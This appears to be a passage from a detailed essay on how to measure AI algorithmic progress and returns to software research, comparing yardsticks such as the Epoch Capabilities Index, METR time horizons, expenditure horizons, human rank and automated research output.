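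Eth and Davidson give a reason why paradigm shifts could matter more after automation than before. With abundant research labor and a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might move from machine learning to methods that need fewer experiments, perhaps even designing systems explicitly instead of training them. An r estimated within deep learning would then be a poor guide to returns under the new methods. Their estimate for algorithms in general is partly meant for this possibility, but it averages over classes of algorithm, half of which barely improved, so it can't be used to tell whether the next paradigm would improve much.

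Work on chess engines offers a compromise between removing a jump in efficiency from the data and letting it dominate the growth rate. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the Stockfish developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues kept the jump and fitted a version of the Jones equation in which progress is usually gradual but can occasionally leap. To test the fit, they trained the model on the first 80% of the data and predicted the rest, choosing a split that put the jump in the training part. Otherwise the fitted model gave large jumps almost no probability, and the test mostly measured the penalty for failing to predict this one. Even with the jump included in training, simulations from the fitted model seldom produce one that large. This approach can therefore keep a shift from distorting the estimate of r, but it can't predict when the next shift will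 come.

The estimate from a single paradigm seems the better starting point for the first months after AI research is automated, because the automated researchers would begin with the current recipe and chips. It is probably too low for predicting how far progress could go before it stopped, because it leaves out paradigm shifts.

### A calibration in ECI points

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that h is 1. In their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in human labor or compute, h is the product of two responses, that of research effort to AI capabilities and that of capabilities to software efficiency. For r, they divide threefold yearly software progress by threefold yearly growth in research input, which gives 1. For the response of capabilities, they use the slope of ECI against training compute, about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold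 increase. That leaves the response of research effort, on which they have almost no evidence, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Acceleration would become self-sustaining if one more ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

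They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' labor is only part of what research needs, so the true effect on research effort is probably smaller. They conclude that the feedback loop has been too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

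The 15% threshold depends on the estimate of software progress, which depends on the reference task. The paper lists several estimates, and the threshold can be recalculated for each, assuming research input still grows threefold a year.

| Software progress | Source of the estimate | r | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
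| 2.5-fold a year | Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold a year | Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining loss | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold a year | Whitfill and colleagues, all of training | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold a year | Ho's 2026 best guess, all of training | 2.10 | 7% |

With tenfold progress, the 9% estimate is above the threshold, which reverses the conclusion. This doesn't show that an explosion is under way, because that estimate is probably too high and research input may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input grew fivefold a year, the threshold with threefold software progress would rise to about 23%.

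The 9% figure also assumes that each of the 16 points helped equally. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise with capability, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The gain from the most recent points therefore matters more than the average, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

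The choice of units doesn't matter as long as all three numbers use the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, so one ECI point is a 2.7-fold increase. Another definition would change the two responses in opposite directions and leave their product unchanged. Replacing software efficiency A with A^k multiplies r by k and divides the response of capabilities by k, so these changes also cancel.

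Their calibration, however, combines numbers from different reference tasks. The r comes from pretraining loss, while the 6.5 describes how ECI responds to training compute. Multiplying them assumes that a threefold gain in efficiency at predicting text raises ECI as much as tripling training compute would. If the efficiency of reaching a given ECI score were really growing tenfold a year while efficiency on text grew threefold, the product would be too small by a factor of 2.1.

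### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single capability score may also combine abilities that matter for different questions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which determine how much AI contributes to the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI systems could improve very fast at AI research without becoming much better at most other work.

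Whether efficiency accelerates depends only on how narrow capabilities respond to software. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, their gains from each doubling of efficiency must not shrink too quickly. The paper suggests why these gains might shrink quickly. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems, and more scale could be enough for them to do the same in algorithm design, while a shortage of suitable data holds back messier practical skills.

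The reference task for r should therefore depend on what the forecaster wants to know. For predicting whether the loop will start, the most relevant tasks are those that make up AI research, even if most users never need them. For predicting how soon AI will transform the rest of the economy, a high r on coding and mathematics may be of little use. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, mainly in areas where computers can easily check results, such as software and mathematics. They also describe how it might spread, for instance if a narrow system found a way for models to learn from very few examples.

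ECI is not designed to separate the two. Epoch AI publishes subject-specific versions of the index, which rank the leading models differently. A company that switched from Claude Fable 5.1 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would have gained two points on the general index and lost three on the software engineering index. The software engineering index is probably closer to AI research than the general one, but it leaves out much of the work, such as choosing which experiments to run.

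Even within AI research, progress may be fast on some parts and slow on others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two parts that both use compute, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each part uses half the compute. Making the improvable part ten times as efficient makes the whole system only 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement in that part alone can make the system more than twice as efficient. A forecaster who measured only the improvable part would find a high r throughout, even as the growth of overall efficiency slowed to a stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect the largest early gains in areas where results are easy to check, such as making inference faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures.

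## Yardsticks proposed in place of a single fixed task

Forecasters can replace a single reference task by linking many short comparisons, combining a large set of tasks, or measuring progress in human time, money or research labor. Most of these yardsticks avoid an undefined multiplier by assuming something about tasks that the old method could not do. The assumption is easy to miss when it is part of a formula or a choice of units.

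### Linked comparisons

Researchers could compare each method only with its immediate predecessor, at a target both can reach, and multiply the gains. If method 2 needs a third as much compute as method 1, and method 3 needs a third as much as method 2, the gain from method 1 to method 3 is ninefold. This avoids having to run method 1 at a target it can't reach. Companies may already do something like this, if Davidson is right that they compare each new model with methods only a few months old.

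Three hypothetical methods show how much the result depends on where the links are. With T units of training compute, they reach capabilities of 0.6T/(T + 1), 0.8T/(T + 1) and T/(T + 1), which level off at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| Target for methods 1 and 2 | Gain | Target for methods 2 and 3 | Gain | Linked gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 9 |

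Only the middle row matches a direct comparison at one of its targets. At 0.5, method 1 needs 5 units of compute and method 3 needs 1. The ninefold gain in the last row is the product of a gain at 0.5 and a gain at 0.7, but method 1 cannot reach 0.7 with any amount of compute.

A chain also leaves out the gain from making a task possible. For the linear program with 29 million variables that Koch and colleagues described, it would include the 200-fold speed-up after the first solution but not the progress that led to that solution.

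### New goods in price indices

Statisticians who measure inflation face the same difficulty. A price index compares the cost of a basket of goods in two years, and the result depends on whether the basket holds what people bought in the earlier year or in the later one.

Suppose that in one year efficiency grows 1.2-fold at predicting text and tenfold at mathematics, and the share of compute that users devote to text falls from 90% to 40%, with the rest going to mathematics. The old mix of work now takes 0.9/1.2 + 0.1/10 = 0.76 times as much compute as before, a 1.3-fold gain. The new mix would have taken 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.5 times as much compute with the old methods, a 6.5-fold gain. Economists often take the geometric mean of the two gains, here 2.9, which is a compromise between correct answers to different questions.

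Statistical agencies narrow the gap by updating the basket often and linking the comparisons between successive periods. This works for goods whose importance changes gradually, but a good that did not exist last year has no earlier price to compare with. Agencies usually add such a good to the index once it has two prices, and count only the price changes after the first. If a task that no model could do last year costs $50 this year and $5 next year, the index records a tenfold fall in price and nothing for the change from impossible to $50.

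In 1940, the British economist John Hicks suggested using a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good, when a new good has no earlier price. Suppose nobody would pay more than $500 for a task because a human expert charges that much. A statistician would treat last year's price as $500, so the task is ten times cheaper this year, at $50, and will be 100 times cheaper next year, at $5. The gain is finite even though T_old(c), the compute the old method needs, does not exist.

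Nobody observes a reservation price, so economists estimate it by extending a demand curve to the point where sales reach zero. That point is usually far from any real data, and the estimate depends heavily on the shape they assume for the curve. A reservation price also measures what the task is worth to a buyer. It could help show whether a new capability matters economically, but not how much compute a company would have needed to reach it with older methods.

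In the 1990s, the American economist William Nordhaus estimated the price of light instead of the price of lamps. Candles, oil lamps, gas and electric bulbs are different goods, but all produce lumens. By his estimate, 1,000 lumen-hours took more than five hours of work to buy in 1800 and less than a second in 1992. He concluded that conventional indices had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of roughly 900 to 1,600, mostly because they left out the savings when people switched from one technology to the next.

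Pretraining loss is the closest thing AI has to the lumen, since LSTMs and transformers both predict text. But few people use a reasoning model to get predicted text for its own sake, whereas people who buy light do want lumens. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed for almost three years while the models became far better at science and programming. Nordhaus's approach needs a service that every technology provides and that captures most of what people want from the newest one, and nobody has found such a service for AI.

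### Many tasks on one scale

An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) replaces the single task with a large collection of benchmarks. Models rarely have scores on all the same benchmarks, so the index links them through the ones they share. In the formula Ho and colleagues fitted, a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

For example, suppose every benchmark has a slope of 1. Model X scores 73% on benchmark A and 27% on benchmark B, which puts it one unit above A and one unit below B. B is therefore two units harder than A. Model Y has not been tested on A, but it scores 73% on B, so it is one unit above B, three units above A and two units above X. The formula predicts that Y would score 95% on A.

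With real data the scores conflict, so the fit finds the capabilities and difficulties whose predicted scores are closest overall to the real ones. Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer scores because they provide too few links. They also had to set the scale's zero and unit by convention, since adding a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretching the whole scale, doesn't change the predicted scores.

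Unlike a price chain, this index gives credit for new abilities. If an old model is five units below a hard new benchmark, the formula predicts a score of 0.7%, and a newer model that scores 50% gets credit for the full five units. The assumed S-curve serves the same purpose as Hicks's reservation price, because it puts a finite distance between almost never succeeding and succeeding half the time. That distance often can't be checked against the data, because an old model that gets zero out of 100 questions could be five units below the benchmark or fifteen.

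A broader objection, which circulated in August 2026, is that general capability has no natural scale. An IQ test can rank people, but it can't establish that the step from 85 to 100 represents the same difference in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145, because the spacing comes from how psychologists construct the scale. Likewise, the spacing between models on ECI comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. Other curves might fit about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

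Ho and colleagues unintentionally provide a good illustration. They found that their capability scores C predict METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85) through the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the first scale, which corresponds to about 4 minutes on the second, and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which corresponds to about 3 hours. Capability therefore rose by 1.05 units on the first scale and about 48-fold on the second. Linear growth on the first scale is exponential growth on the second, and no experiment can show which scale gives the true size of the improvement.

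The objection is less damaging for efficiency multipliers, because stretching the capability scale leaves them unchanged. It threatens results that use distances on the scale, such as the estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 ECI points, or the finding that progress doubled in speed in 2024. Even if the scale is accepted, the index is only a rough detector of changes in speed. When Ho and colleagues simulated models that suddenly began improving twice as fast, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

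The ranking of models also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. People write benchmarks to separate the models of their day, and many written since 2024 test mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are good at both, so some of their lead on the index may come from the change in benchmarks. Epoch AI can reweight the benchmarks, but someone still has to decide how much mathematics should count compared with writing.

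### Human working time

METR's time horizon measures AI capability by how long tasks take skilled people. That time is the same whether or not an older model could attempt the task, so the unit doesn't depend on a baseline AI method.

To measure it, METR collected 228 software tasks that a program can score automatically. Software engineers tried each task, usually about four times in total, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. AI systems then attempted the same tasks repeatedly. A simple version of the calculation assumes that a model's chance of success p on a task of length t follows

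ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

where a is the model's ability and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

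The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by replacing log₂ t with a flexible curve fitted to METR's data from 26 AI systems. The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, although some take people ten times as long as others. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

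This could mislead a forecaster. If difficulty rose by 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2 units between 30 minutes and 5 hours, and AI ability grew by one unit a year, models' horizons would go from 3 to 30 minutes in about ten weeks, then take two years to reach 5 hours. A chart of true horizons would show fast growth and then slow growth, even though ability grew at a constant rate.

METR's published chart has less of this problem because its straight line ignores the flat stretch, so its estimates track ability on the whole set of tasks more closely than they track human time. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates without converting them to minutes, and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's chart (R² = 0.996). The chart is a good record of progress on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are less reliable, especially for models of the GPT-4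 era. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks much longer than a day.

The trend was also more reliable than the individual time horizons in other checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical ones. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. METR has not published the data needed to test this.

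Results also become more sensitive to modeling choices as models approach the limit of the task set. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four reasonable trends to the data equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method outside software, to mathematical puzzles, and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than constants that describe a model.

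The choice of tasks may matter most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests in METR's November update that call for judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

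A constant gap like this would not affect growth rates, so it would not change an estimate of r, the returns to software research. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The ratios are rough because the companies' tasks and scoring differ from METR's. Even so, a forecaster would probably get a lower estimate of r from internal horizons than from benchmark horizons.

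### The budget at which people catch up

Time horizons rely on pass-or-fail scores and don't specify how much money an AI agent may spend. For optimization problems, METR has proposed the expenditure horizon, which improves on both points. It is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than people with the same money, and above it people achieve more.

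Suppose people can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500. An agent's gains come quickly at first and then level off, so that spending x dollars on it yields a gain of 2% × x/(x + 2,000). Both achieve 1.2% at $3,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. A stronger agent whose gains level off at 6% instead of 2% has a horizon of $13,000.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six long optimization attempts with AI agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but retesting showed that they had picked lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The estimated horizons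 across the six attempts were between $0 and $3,000, which is small compared with what people have put into the contest.

Those figures are rough. Running experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, and METR thinks its setup wasted much of that. The measure also covers only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either. METR mentions an alternative measure, the money a company saves by using the agent until the next dollar would buy more work from a person. In the example, the company switches after spending about $1,160 on work that people would have charged about $1,840 for. It saves about $680, less than a quarter of the expenditure horizon.

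METR acknowledges that the expenditure horizon exists only if the two curves cross, which requires the agent's returns to shrink faster than people's. An agent that kept finding a 1% gain for every $1,000 would beat people at every budget and have no expenditure horizon. METR suggests switching to other measures at that point, such as the agent's cost per 1% gain. The expenditure horizon could therefore track progress up to automated research, but forecasters couldn't use it to compare later systems. The efficiency multiplier fails in a similar way when the old method cannot catch up with the new one, as people here cannot catch up with the agent.

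### Human rank

Another approach converts effective compute into human terms. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt asks what AI developers would gain from better software after AI systems had taken over AI research. He guesses that developers would divide each tenfold gain in effective compute among more copies, faster copies and more skilled copies.

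| What improves | For each tenfold gain | For a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 3-fold | about 700-fold |
| Speed of each copy | 1.25-fold | about 4-fold |
| Rank among human professionals | 20-fold | about 60 million-fold |

A 20-fold improvement in rank takes a system from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best. To extend the ranking past first place, Greenblatt imagines several Earths and picks the best engineer from all of them. He suspects that rank understates progress beyond the human range, so he also offers a version in standard deviations that adds about 1.2 for each tenfold increase. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. A million-fold increase would add 7.2, taking a system from just below the best people to about six standard deviations above them.

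Readers can picture this yardstick, but the conversion rate is its weak part, and Greenblatt himself calls the argument speculative and confusing. He bases the figure mainly on the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams, and on the gaps between o1-preview, o1 and o3 on a mathematics competition and on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Each gap is about one standard deviation. Comparing brain size with IQ in people suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations for a tenfold increase, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4.

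The conversion also reintroduces a reference task, because someone first has to measure the tenfold gain in effective compute, and the result can depend heavily on the task, as it does for reasoning models. Between GPT-4o and o3, the multiplier was about 1 measured by pretraining loss and about 30 measured by ECI. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain, o3 would be no better than GPT-4o by the first measure and 1.8 standard deviations better by the second. Using competition problems to set the conversion rate makes sense only if the gain in effective compute is also measured on something like competition problems.

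Beyond the best human, neither scale refers to anyone who exists. Greenblatt thinks that developers could already build a Go program that would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that for some tasks no number of Earths would produce a human who could compete. Rank then has to be inferred from the assumed shape of a curve, as does the price of a good that nobody could buy. He acknowledges this and recommends a great deal of uncertainty about how skills scale beyond the human range.

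### Years of progress

Forecasters can state progress in years instead of converting it into compute. Davidson treats a tenfold gain in effective compute as one year, while Greenblatt puts a year of overall progress, including growth in training compute, at about 15-fold. A million-fold gain is six years at Davidson's rate and about five at Greenblatt's.

Years of AI progress are better measured by what AI systems achieved in past years than by effective compute. If they took two years to get from the level of a typical employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, five more years of progress at the same rate would take them two and a half such gaps further. New abilities count in full, because the yardstick includes everything the field achieved in that time, even things older models could not do at any budget.

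The amount of progress in a year varies. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals almost three years of progress at the old pace or about a year and a half at the new one. A forecast of "ten years of progress in one year" could therefore mean 80 points or 150. Any measure whose rate of improvement has changed has much the same ambiguity.

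Measuring progress in years also becomes circular when AI speeds up AI research. If part of last year's progress came from AI assistance, a forecaster who uses last year as the unit and then adds the effect of automation counts that assistance twice. Greenblatt recommends adjusting past years for this, but that requires knowing how much AI had already helped.

According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. Applying this threshold requires choosing the earlier period. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR used March 2024 to October 2025 and estimated that Anthropic's progress has since been about twice as fast, with a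 range from 1.3 to 3. Cotra thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

### Research output

The argument about a software intelligence explosion depends on how much research AI systems can do, so an obvious yardstick is the research labor that a model replaces. If a company's 100 researchers produce as much with one model as 150 would without AI, and as much with its successor as 200 would, AI's contribution has doubled from 50 researchers to 100. That is one doubling in the units the feedback loop requires, regardless of what happened to loss or benchmark scores, and a new ability counts to the extent that it helps research.

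Using a single number of replaced researchers, however, assumes that quantity can substitute for quality. Tadepalli points out that the standard model of research makes this assumption, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is implausible, and so is the same claim about huge numbers of copies of a weak AI system. No number of copies could do some research tasks, just as no amount of compute is enough for a method that levels off below the target.

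This is why his model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency on those tasks. If the different kinds of task complement each other, the human-only tasks limit the whole. With L human researchers and a share α of tasks that AI can do, research output can never exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

however much AI labor is available. Here σ measures how easily one kind of task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. With a quarter of tasks automated, output can at most double. With half automated, it can grow about sixfold, and with 90%, about 370-fold. The amount of research labor that a million copies of a model can replace thus depends mostly on which tasks are left for people.

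Using this model, Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and for the share of tasks automated, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 1.07 and 3.45, respectively. When he varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though he cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency growth on fixed tasks, which still depends on the choice of reference task, accounted for 45% of the variation in the outcome, the largest share of any input.

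Nobody outside the companies can observe the automated share. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead infers the share from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that tasks become rarer at a steady rate as they get longer. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If judgment makes some short tasks hard, as METR's tests of evaluation design suggest, his method overstates the automated share. And if equal multiples of human time don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty for tasks longer than a day, recent growth in horizons is a poor guide to how quickly AI will automate the rest.

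Direct measurement is difficult too. METR explained in January 2026 that turning a time horizon into a speed-up requires knowing how much faster people finish tasks of each length with a given model, which would take much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools. Respondents reported a fourfold gain in one survey and about a twofold gain in another, but METR attaches heavy cautions to both. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in lines of code that engineers merged, but code is only one part of research, and more of it isn't necessarily better.

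Companies have the best evidence, but they also have reasons not to share it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it, so publishing it would not by itself settle how much labor the models replace. Research output is still the right unit for the feedback argument, but for now it is more useful for checking whether another yardstick gets the direction of change right than for estimating a growth rate.

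### Training old recipes at new scales

The most direct fix is to run the comparison that the effective compute figure assumes. A company can train models with both last year's recipe and this year's at several sizes, up to the largest it can afford, and calculate the multiplier from the two curves. This also tests whether the multiplier grows with scale.

Training one recipe with 1%, 3% and 10% of a frontier run's compute uses 14% of a frontier run. Doing this for two recipes uses 28%, which is manageable. But the old recipe needs its own tuning at each size, or it will look worse than it is. Five attempts at each size for both recipes would bring the total to 1.4 frontier runs, and few companies would use that much compute for a comparison with a method they have already replaced.

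The old method also needs more compute than the new one to reach the same target, which limits the targets researchers can test. If the multiplier is 3 and the company uses at most 10% of a frontier run's compute on any one model, it can check the multiplier only at targets that the new method reaches with at most about 3% of a frontier run's compute. If the multiplier is 100, the limit is 0.1%. The larger the gain, the further below the frontier researchers must measure it, so a shift between paradigms is harder to check than a year of ordinary improvement.

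Researchers can give both methods the same compute and compare what they achieve. This comparison is always possible because neither method has to match the other's performance. It yields a difference in capability instead of a multiplier, and the size of that difference means little without a natural scale. Researchers could instead list the tasks that only the new method completes at equal compute, much as Koch and colleagues counted newly solvable problems. For reasoning models, equal compute has to include inference compute.
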